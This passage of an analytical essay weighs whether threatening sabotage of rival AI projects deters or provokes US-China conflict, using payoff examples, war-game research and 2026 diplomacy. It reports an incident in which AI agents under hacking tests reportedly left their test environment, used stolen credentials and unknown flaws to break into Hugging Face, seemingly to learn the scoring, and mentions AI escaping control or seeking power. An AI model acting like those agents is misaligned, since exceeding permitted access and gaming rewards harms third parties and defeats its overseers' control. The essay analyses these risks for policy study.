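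None of these forecasters had data, and their estimates range from 11% to 60% mostly because they disagree about whether Chinese leaders will believe in superintelligence and how much sabotage counts. Delaney treats MAIM's lasting stability as a separate question, which depends on whether the two governments can verify each other's compliance. His 25% therefore includes cases in which the arrangement holds for a year and then one side secretly rushes to build superintelligence.

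### Vulnerable on purpose

Two RAND proposals from 2026 would make AI projects harder to sabotage rather than keep them vulnerable. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while each disperses, hides and defends its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient, following the example of the changes that made the nuclear rivalry safer. A country that could withstand an attack would have less reason to fear one, and its rival would have less to gain by trying.

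Hendrycks and Khoja had already objected to a race for superintelligence between hardened projects, which they think would cause panic because nobody could see into a rival's project or stop it. Whether they are right depends on whether submarines and mobile missiles would still deter a country with superintelligence. If they would, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly expect, China could tolerate an American project that it couldn't reach. If they wouldn't, every improvement in the security of American data centers would bring China closer to having no way to stop the project short of war.

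## Does the threat of sabotage prevent a war or start one?

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the American AI model Agent-2, American hackers attack the Chinese AI company DeepCent in response, and both countries then move forces around Taiwan. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect the threat of such sabotage to prevent war. The conclusions differ mainly because AI 2027 and MAIM's supporters assume different odds that sabotage works.

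Dean forecast that American sabotage would slow DeepCent's research by 2% in December 2026 and 3% in April 2027, before and after the story's February attack. An attack that weak angers a rival without giving it a reason to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues think a large AI project is fairly easy to sabotage. If they are right, a government might never start racing, because it would expect to lose its project.

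### Two thresholds

Suppose a country that is ahead in AI gets 5 if it holds back and 10 if it races and wins. If it races, its rival's sabotage succeeds with probability s and leaves the leader with 0. Racing is then worth 10 × (1 − s) to the leader on average, which is more than 5 as long as s is below 0.5.

The laggard gains 10 if its attack stops the leader, which happens with probability s. Whether or not the attack works, there is an even chance that the leader retaliates and the laggard loses 3, so its expected loss is 1.5. It therefore attacks if 10s is greater than 1.5, that is, if s is above 0.15.

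| Chance that sabotage works | The leader | The laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | Races | Doesn't attack |
| 15% to 50% | Races | Attacks |
| Above 50% | Holds back | Has no race to stop |

The middle range of s is the most dangerous. If s is 30%, the leader expects 7 from racing, the laggard expects a net gain of 1.5 from attacking, and there is a 50% chance of retaliation. Better sabotage can therefore make conflict more or less likely. Raising s from 10% to 30% leads the laggard to attack, and raising it further to 60% ends the attacks.

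A leader can also turn a standoff into a conflict by improving its security, for example by cutting its rival's odds of successful sabotage from 60% to 30%. It would have to get those odds below 15% to escape the conflict. If that took two years, the leader might spend most of that time in the middle range, where conflict occurs.

Dean's forecast, which follows the race ending of *AI 2027*, resembles this middle range. In it, both countries race, and each slows the other's research without stopping it. The match is only rough because his percentages measure lost speed rather than the chance of stopping a project.

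The example fits the February attack less well. Nobody should attack at odds near zero, and in the story the leader attacks to punish a theft. The leader may also expect little harm from DeepCent's weaker hackers. If the expected harm from retaliation were only 0.2, an attack would be worthwhile at any s above 2%. Dean also expects both sides to begin with hidden attacks, because a lasting bug could disrupt a rival for weeks or months, and to care less about secrecy once relations are already bad.

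### What the example leaves out

The leader's payoff of 0 after sabotage favors MAIM. A country whose AI project fails still has its army, its economy and most of its researchers, so it may be nearly as well off as if it had held back. With a payoff of 4, it would race whenever s was below about 83%. The laggard's gain of 10 is also too high if the attack only delays the leader. A delay of a few weeks might be worth 2, and the laggard would then attack only if s were above 75%.

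A real government also has several kinds of sabotage to choose from. A missile strike might work 80% of the time but carry a 90% chance of retaliation, with a loss of 12. The laggard would expect to gain 8 and lose almost 11, so the leader could ignore the threat. A cyberattack that works 30% of the time would be worth carrying out, but it wouldn't persuade the leader to hold back. MAIM needs a reliable method that brings little enough retaliation for the laggard to use it.

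Neither side knows s, and each acts on its own guess. Suppose the laggard's hackers have found a flaw that gives them a 70% chance of success, while the leader thinks its security has cut that chance to 30%. The leader races and the laggard attacks, although the leader would have been deterred if it had known the true odds. The laggard could correct the leader's mistake by revealing the flaw, but the leader would then fix it.

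Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who has studied many war games about hacking, made a similar point in slides published by NSI (2018). She had found no evidence from war games that cyber operations are effective signals. It is hard to link an operation to its effect, and statements are easy to make, so they are not very convincing.

An attacker can also try again. Three independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, would have about a 49% chance of stopping the project, although each would risk retaliation. Barnett and Scher list the feasibility of repeated sabotage among their open questions. They add that governments are slow and may not develop the sabotage methods in time.

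The size of a possible disaster may do little to restrain a government that is racing, according to the game-theoretic paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In its nuclear comparison, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons, D is the damage if the strike fails, and I is a fixed loss from acting. With I at 1 and π at 0.5, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify a strike if D is 100, and more than 202 if D is 200. Peace is therefore more stable when a nuclear war would do more damage.

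In the paper's AGI race, there is no credible threat of a second strike, and a government that waits doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. The threshold for deploying AGI therefore doesn't depend on D, the harm a catastrophe would do. MAIM can be seen as an attempt to put a penalty back into the calculation. But losing a training run is a much smaller penalty than nuclear retaliation, which may be why the threat of sabotage has to be so reliable.

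### Have cyberattacks led to war?

The 50% chance of retaliation in the example is a guess. Past cyberattacks suggest it is too high for military retaliation, though perhaps not for retaliation by cyberattack. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* summarizes decades of research, including work by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness. That research found that digital conflict hasn't caused the death and destruction early writers predicted and doesn't typically lead states to escalate.

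Stuxnet fits this pattern. Iran didn't respond with missiles, but many analysts considered the cyberattacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013 to be its revenge. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over the attacks.

Experiments have given similar results. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes war games that researchers ran with military officers and university students, then turned into survey experiments with online respondents. The researchers concluded that hacking lets states manage escalation "in the shadows". In related experiments, people who could choose from a wide range of responses to a military crisis used cyber options to calm it more often than not.

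The Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* covers Schneider's study of war games held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016. Each game had 150 to 200 American officials and experts, who could use any instrument of national power. Schneider found decision makers "surprisingly reluctant" to use cyber weapons, even in crises that escalated into armed conflict. This is reassuring about the risk of war, but it is a problem for MAIM, which depends on leaders being willing to order sabotage.

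The public also seems to treat hacking differently from bombing. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, Sarah Kreps and Schneider found in 2019 that people are less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Schneider's slides describe a survey of this kind, with nine versions of an attack on an American power plant that varied the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the harm it did.

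Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that American casualties greatly increased support for retaliatory airstrikes. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports on a survey by Leal and Musgrave in which support for harsher retaliation rose as people judged an attack more severe, with no clear dividing line. Corrupting a training run would kill nobody, but an attack on a data center's power supply could kill people if the same grid served hospitals.

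How well the attacker hides may affect escalation even more than the weapon does. *Responding to Uncertainty* uses a survey experiment to argue that covertness has the largest effect, by changing how certain the victim is about who attacked and how soon it finds out. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that retaliation is more likely, but milder, when the attacker denies responsibility.

If denial raised the chance of retaliation from 50% to 70% but halved the harm from it, the laggard's expected loss in the example would fall from 1.5 to about 1, and it would attack whenever s was above about 10%. Deniable sabotage would therefore be more tempting and would lead to more frequent retaliation, though each round would do less harm.

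In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan give some reasons for this restraint. Secrecy and deniability give leaders room to avoid retaliating, and leaders may not want to lose the intelligence that hidden access provides. They make a narrow exception for attacks that threaten the digital systems nuclear forces depend on, because these could cause unintended escalation.

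*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game with 580 players. Uncertainty and fear about their own cyber vulnerabilities gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in their ability to hack the enemy's nuclear command system was more dangerous, because it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. A Hoover Institution article adds that states may underestimate the danger of using such a hack during a conventional war.

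None of this research covers the case that matters most, a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) points out that nobody has any experience of cyber operations in such a crisis, and recommends that policymakers temper or abandon the hope that hacking can calm one. The historical record may also understate the risk of escalation, because governments tend to carry out the attacks they expect to get away with.

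### Why an AI project may be different

Past restraint may be due partly to weak weapons. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have almost always been tactical because attackers couldn't predict the effects with confidence or gather enough experts for a sophisticated, large-scale attack. AI agents, which can pursue a goal through many steps without supervision, might remove some of these limits. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) makes a similar prediction about AI that could conduct an attack from start to finish. A rival with better tools would have a higher s, but the victim would also suffer more and have a stronger reason to retaliate.

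The target would also be more important than in most past attacks. A government that believed superintelligence would decide its future could see sabotage of its leading AI project as an attack on its survival. Iran cared a great deal about the centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged, but it was much weaker than the countries that probably built the worm. The United States and China could each respond with far more force than Iran could.

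MAIM would also remove some of the secrecy that Lonergan and Lonergan think keeps cyber conflict calm. Its supporters want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate. If a training run failed after a public threat, the victim's leaders would find it hard to call the failure an accident, and their domestic critics might demand a response.

An attack on an AI company could also accidentally disrupt software the military uses. The US military already runs a version of Claude on Amazon's cloud. If saboteurs trying only to slow down research cut off software that officers were using in a crisis, the officers might mistake the outage for the start of a war.

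CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise in July 2026 showed how hard such a judgment could be. A bipartisan group from two congressional committees played Washington, while an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 past Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The game was set in the summer of 2027, when a Chinese exercise was effectively quarantining Taiwan. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, and won a target by placing three more tokens on it than its opponent.

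In the first round, the Chinese AI concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. The damage was small, but American leaders would have had to spend those days working out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one. The game didn't test how they would decide. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding and Dickson concluded from other games, in which cyberattacks killed people, that American policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict.

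Sabotage could also lead to a crisis over Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* mentions a published scenario in which China does not blockade the island until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on its AI development. That scenario is closer to what critics of MAIM fear than anything in *AI 2027*, where the two sides only move their forces.

### Stray agents and false accusations

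In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had been testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to CSIS, the agents had found a way onto the internet, then combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws. Independent investigators from METR thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

Rendall and colleagues cite the reports on this incident, and a UK AI Security Institute report on a security incident that month, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward. In September, AP reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

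The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, and the company disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Both companies were American, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. If the agents had entered a Chinese AI laboratory instead, Beijing might have spent that week deciding how to respond to an American attack.

China's leaders would already have had reason to be suspicious. In March, Beijing objected to reports that the Pentagon was exploring AI tools for possible cyberattacks on Chinese infrastructure, according to OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026). An American denial in July would have been true but hard for China to believe, because a real saboteur could now blame a stray agent.

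The clues that investigators use can also mislead them. In August 2026, Taipei Times reported that attackers had broken into a government's systems with a hacking tool built from open-source AI agents. Researchers at the Israeli company Dream Security suspected a link to China because internal messages were in simplified Chinese. They may be right, but an agent running on a Chinese model might write its notes in Chinese no matter who operated it, and anyone who wanted to put the blame on China could tell an agent to write in Chinese.

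Whom a government blames for an intrusion would depend heavily on its suspicions beforehand. Suppose that in a quiet month there is a 5% chance that stray agents or criminals break into a national AI laboratory, and a 2% chance that the rival government does. If staff then find an intrusion they can't identify, the chance that the rival is responsible is 2 in 7, or about 29%. During a crisis over Taiwan, the 2% might become 20%, and the chance that the rival is responsible for the same intrusion would be 80%.

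Failed training runs raise the same problem, because a government that expects sabotage may mistake an ordinary crash for it. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarized discussions in which experts worried about attribution and escalation. The experts also thought that many AI companies' security left them open to undetected break-ins. A company that can't detect a break-in can't rule out sabotage when a run fails.

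Mistakes of this kind also weaken deterrence. If a leader that held back still had a 20% chance of losing its project to sabotage because a rival wrongly thought it was racing, holding back would be worth 4 in the example instead of 5. The leader would then race if s was below 60%.

There is a Cold War precedent for a machine straying into an adversary's territory during a crisis. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane on a mission near the North Pole got lost and flew into Soviet airspace. The Soviet Union sent fighters after it. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. By then both leaders were looking for a way out of the crisis, which made an innocent explanation easier to accept.

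### Racing carries escalation risks too

These dangers count against MAIM only if the alternative is safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't in any country's interest, and they consider deterrence as one way to discourage it. They think both racing and deterrence could lead to nuclear escalation.

A race gives countries that are behind a reason for preventive war. It also speeds up the development of autonomous weapons and AI that might locate nuclear forces, and it leaves governments less time to negotiate or defuse a crisis.

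Deterrence has other dangers. If AI projects became well protected against hackers and spies, missiles would be the only remaining way to sabotage them. A government might then fire on a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced model there, perhaps after the rival had started hiding its work. Deterrence also fails if an important decision maker doesn't know about the threat or doesn't believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't determine whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

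They use a simple game to explain why countries race. After they adjust the payoffs for the dangers of a race and the difficulty of winning one outright, each country gets 3 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, and if both race, each gets 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in a narrow sense. In their game, racing is never worse for a country than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival favors racing. They reply that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. On their numbers, restraint is the better choice if it cuts the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 60% to below 40%. They warn that the numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

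The threat of sabotage could make restraint easier to justify. If it lowered the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, a country would do better to hold back whenever its rival was less than 50% likely to race, even if its own choice had no influence on the rival.

But a race without MAIM would still involve sabotage. The laggard in the two-threshold example attacks because s is above 0.15, whether or not anyone has announced a doctrine. Announcing the threat helps if it convinces the leader that s is above the upper threshold. With the methods that look usable now, it probably wouldn't, because a cyberattack on a well-run project would often fail and would usually delay the project by only weeks. An announced threat would then be more likely to add conflict than to prevent it. Research on past cyberattacks suggests that the conflict would mostly be more hacking, unless people died or an attack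 reached the systems that control nuclear weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any deterrence to be temporary, since developers won't always need giant data centers. Until then, deterrence could give researchers more time to make AI safe. But a long standoff would also encourage each government to train AI systems to prevail over a powerful enemy, which might make the systems more inclined to seek power. Systems trained that way could be more likely than OpenAI's test agents to break into a foreign network without orders, and their owners would find it harder to convince anyone that the break-in was accidental.

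## What do national security analysts advise?

Proposals for how the United States should handle AGI range from a government crash program to a standing threat to attack anyone who comes close to building it. An article in The Dispatch (2025) argued for humility, on the grounds that nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do. Many security specialists favor something between the extremes. Some want Washington to prepare to stop China from building AGI, some want it to be able to cope if China succeeds, and others favor inspections or a hotline.

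### Preparing to stop China

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. He considers how the United States might intervene. He supposes that AGI is close or already exists, and asks what each government would then have to decide, but he doesn't forecast when AGI will arrive.

He doubts that Beijing is pursuing AGI as hard as Silicon Valley is. AGI is becoming a higher priority for China, but it isn't the goal that guides Chinese AI developers, and it may never be.

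Stokes describes five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries. It could speed up economic growth, give one country more influence over the world's information, or produce new military capabilities. A misaligned AI could escape human control and do large-scale damage, and AGI's effects on society could change politics at home and abroad. But a country wouldn't become dominant just by having AGI. It would have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might not always find them.

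The choices change over four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that the phases may not be clearly separate, because AGI may not arrive at a single moment that outsiders can observe. One adviser could then tell the president that China was a month from AGI while another said China already had it.

The United States is months ahead, but Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough. He wants Washington to consider in advance how it would respond, including through diplomacy, theft, sabotage and bombing. He argues that China's own alleged theft of American technology would justify stealing Chinese AGI, but notes that for decades American spy agencies haven't been organized to collect technological secrets. Saboteurs could get into a Chinese project physically or by hacking, and he thinks a cyberattack might not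 provoke large-scale retaliation. His last option, bombing, carries the greatest risk of escalation. It includes strikes before China has AGI, and planners would have to weigh the danger of a general war.

Stealing China's AI model is probably the safest hostile option. It would let the United States catch up without destroying anything, and a country that expects to catch up has less reason to fight. The theft might still fail, and a stolen model would be of limited use if China kept improving its own.

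William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called strikes based on how China might use its data centers "the height of recklessness". Stokes's own doubts about AGI lead to a similar objection. In the earlier example of preventive war, a laggard that would lose 2 units in a war attacks only if it thinks a decisive leap is more than about 44% likely. If American officials are 70% sure that China is about to get AGI, and give China a 50% chance of turning it into a decisive advantage, the leap is only 35% likely and they should wait. Anyone who agrees with Stokes that AGI is hard to convert into power should therefore rarely support strikes to prevent it.

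### What the headlines changed

Stokes's summary makes nine recommendations. On intervention, he recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends putting AI on the agenda in talks with China, finding better ways to track progress toward AGI, and setting up programs to soften its effects on society.

News coverage focused mostly on bombing. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presented an option as a proposal. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* said the United States "should" try sabotage, but the same quotation in Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) describes what a country that had fallen behind could do. Both articles also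 describe Stokes as treating AGI as inevitable, when he only assumes this for the sake of argument.

The press had some basis for writing about strikes. At an online event in September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify them, which goes further than a tabletop exercise.

An exercise might make an attack less likely by showing American officials that destroying data centers late in the race would achieve little, as the forum researcher's model suggests. But Chinese officials wouldn't see the results and might take the exercise as preparation for a real attack.

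### Reactions in China

Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. American agencies say Chinese state hackers have been inside American energy and water networks for years, which weakens this complaint.

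The newspaper also pointed out that CNAS's founders included Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Asia policy at the White House, and that extreme ideas could reach the government the same way. This worry is reasonable, since people do move between Washington's research institutes and the government, and Stokes himself has worked in both.

Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing sound calmer, though they were writing about diplomacy, not Stokes. An essay from the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but argues that instability from AI-assisted hacking, biological research or autonomous weapons would spread across borders, so the US and Chinese governments should discuss AI safety whenever their leaders meet. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at the center, suggested in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with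 China to promote AI governance* that the two governments keep their dispute over chip exports out of those talks to improve the atmosphere.

### Riding out a rival's success

The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed at RAND in April 2026, is for a country that may not win the race to AGI. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defenses against new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them. The strategy doesn't aim to get AGI first or to slow anyone down. If it worked, a rival's first breakthrough wouldn't be decisive and an attack on American AI wouldn't be worthwhile.

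*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review of the RAND paper, describes the case against simply racing to AGI, which is that racing works only if the United States gets AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack beforehand, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about a third.

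MAIM depends on both countries' AI projects staying vulnerable, while Rideout tries to make them less vulnerable. Under MAIM, spies have to recognize a dangerous research project early enough for their government to sabotage it. Under Rideout, they have to recognize dangerous uses of AI early enough for their government to counter them, and the blog describes a new intelligence center for this purpose.

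The blog questions whether spies who can't tell when a rival is close to AGI could spot the rival's new weapons. They could spot some of these weapons, because those that take longer to develop, such as ocean sensors and drone fleets, need factories and tests that satellites can see. New hacking tools leave far fewer signs, so Rideout is weakest against them.

The strongest objection to Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of riding out the change is that a fast intelligence explosion may leave no time for countermeasures. If a rival's AI improved itself much faster than American engineers could respond, riding out the change might only postpone defeat. The strategy therefore depends, much like Winter-Levy and Lalwani's confidence in submarines, on how long the defender has to adapt.

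American resilience would reduce an American president's temptation to bomb Chinese data centers, but it also wouldn't reassure China about an American breakthrough. In the example of preventive war, the laggard waits if its chance of winning won't fall below about 31%, and whether it falls that far depends on the laggard's own defenses. China would need a Rideout strategy too, and the blog's author thinks Beijing might read American hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr comes closer to dealing with this problem, because he pairs resilience with a mutual promise not to attack.

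Rideout would require competing companies to disperse their data centers, which makes training less efficient. The blogger doubts RAND's description of the strategy as relatively cheap.

Even so, a country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to race. In a mathematical model from RAND, the decision to speed up is a trade-off between the expected benefit of being first and the risks, which include losing control of AGI and starting a war. Rideout, the ability to survive coming second, would shrink that benefit. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) call for a global security architecture that keeps competitors stable, and they hope to turn a polarized debate toward designing concrete plans.

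### Limits that inspectors can check

Barnett and Scher, the MIRI researchers who favor a halt, suggest that governments first build the means to stop AI development and decide later whether to use them. Their "Off Switch" would consist of the laws, institutions and technical controls needed to monitor dangerous AI work and restrict it on demand. A halt would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades.

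Separating the two decisions is politically shrewd because a government that doesn't fear misaligned AI might still want an Off Switch. Barnett and Scher expect the same controls to help against terrorism and instability between states. They admit that an Off Switch would be hard to build and isn't a complete strategy. They also see a moderate risk that a bad regime locks in its power under a halt.

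The controls would probably start with chips, since training a leading model takes many thousands of them. Better algorithms would gradually make this harder by reducing the computation needed. If that fell threefold each year, as Delaney's reader assumed, a rule covering training runs above 10^27 FLOP today would have to cover runs above about 4 × 10^25 in three years to catch equally capable models. That is only about twice the estimate for GPT-4, so inspectors would have to watch many more data centers.

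Small gaps in inspection matter too. The AI Futures Project's Plan A could leave up to 1.5% of China's chips out of inspectors' reach. Out of a Chinese total of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, that would be about 30,000, nearly twice as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. A secret project of that size would be tiny next to those of the leading companies, but it could still be dangerous if it began with a stolen model and everyone else had stopped.

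The papers collected by Kreps and colleagues conclude that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. One alternative they propose is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military uses from civilian ones. Those uses would be difficult to separate, because a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair the software or break into it.

The political obstacle to an AI arms control treaty is at least as large as the technical ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks such a treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident that America is ahead. But that confidence would also give Trump less reason to accept limits, as it does for the President in *AI 2027*.

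### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little cooperation on AI followed until May 2026, when Xi and Trump met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would start talks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides would work out a "protocol", partly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

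China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, they had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

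The channel could help with stray agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. The researcher Christopher LaRoche calls a hotline a possible "step in the right direction", but says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate. Stephen Wu, an investor, wanted to know whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer the calls.

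LaRoche's problem applies to the earlier example of an unexplained break-in at a national AI laboratory. During a crisis over Taiwan, the chance that the rival government was responsible was 80%. Suppose the rival denies it over the hotline. An innocent government would always deny it, and a guilty one might do so nine times out of ten, so the chance falls only to 78%. Suppose instead that the rival hands over computer logs tracing the break-in to a company's stray agents. If an innocent government could always produce such logs and a guilty one could forge them convincingly one time in five, the chance falls to 44%. The hotline therefore needs rules for sharing evidence, and companies need to be able to find that evidence faster than OpenAI did in July.

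In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November round of US-China AI talks to discuss what counts as a major risk. It also wanted rules on which incidents governments must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if they don't. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

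Beijing doesn't want its dialogue with the United States to replace wider negotiations. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. This position would matter a great deal for a treaty but much less for a hotline.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

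Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen on November 19. Beforehand, Bessent said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI must not carry out major military operations on its own, according to Minval Politika's *Трамп и Си обсудили ограничения на применение искусственного интеллекта в военных целях*. If both militaries kept to the agreement, it would rule out some of the automated escalation in the scenarios. But neither could easily check the other's compliance, and the agreement wouldn't stop a person from ordering sabotage.

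UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the separate dialogue between officials was scheduled for November 27, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade, lead the dialogue. Neither man would plan a cyberattack or a strike on a data center, so the talks would need defense and intelligence officials to deal with either.

Trade disputes could also derail the dialogue. New American restrictions on AI chips are already testing the friendlier relations between the United States and China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
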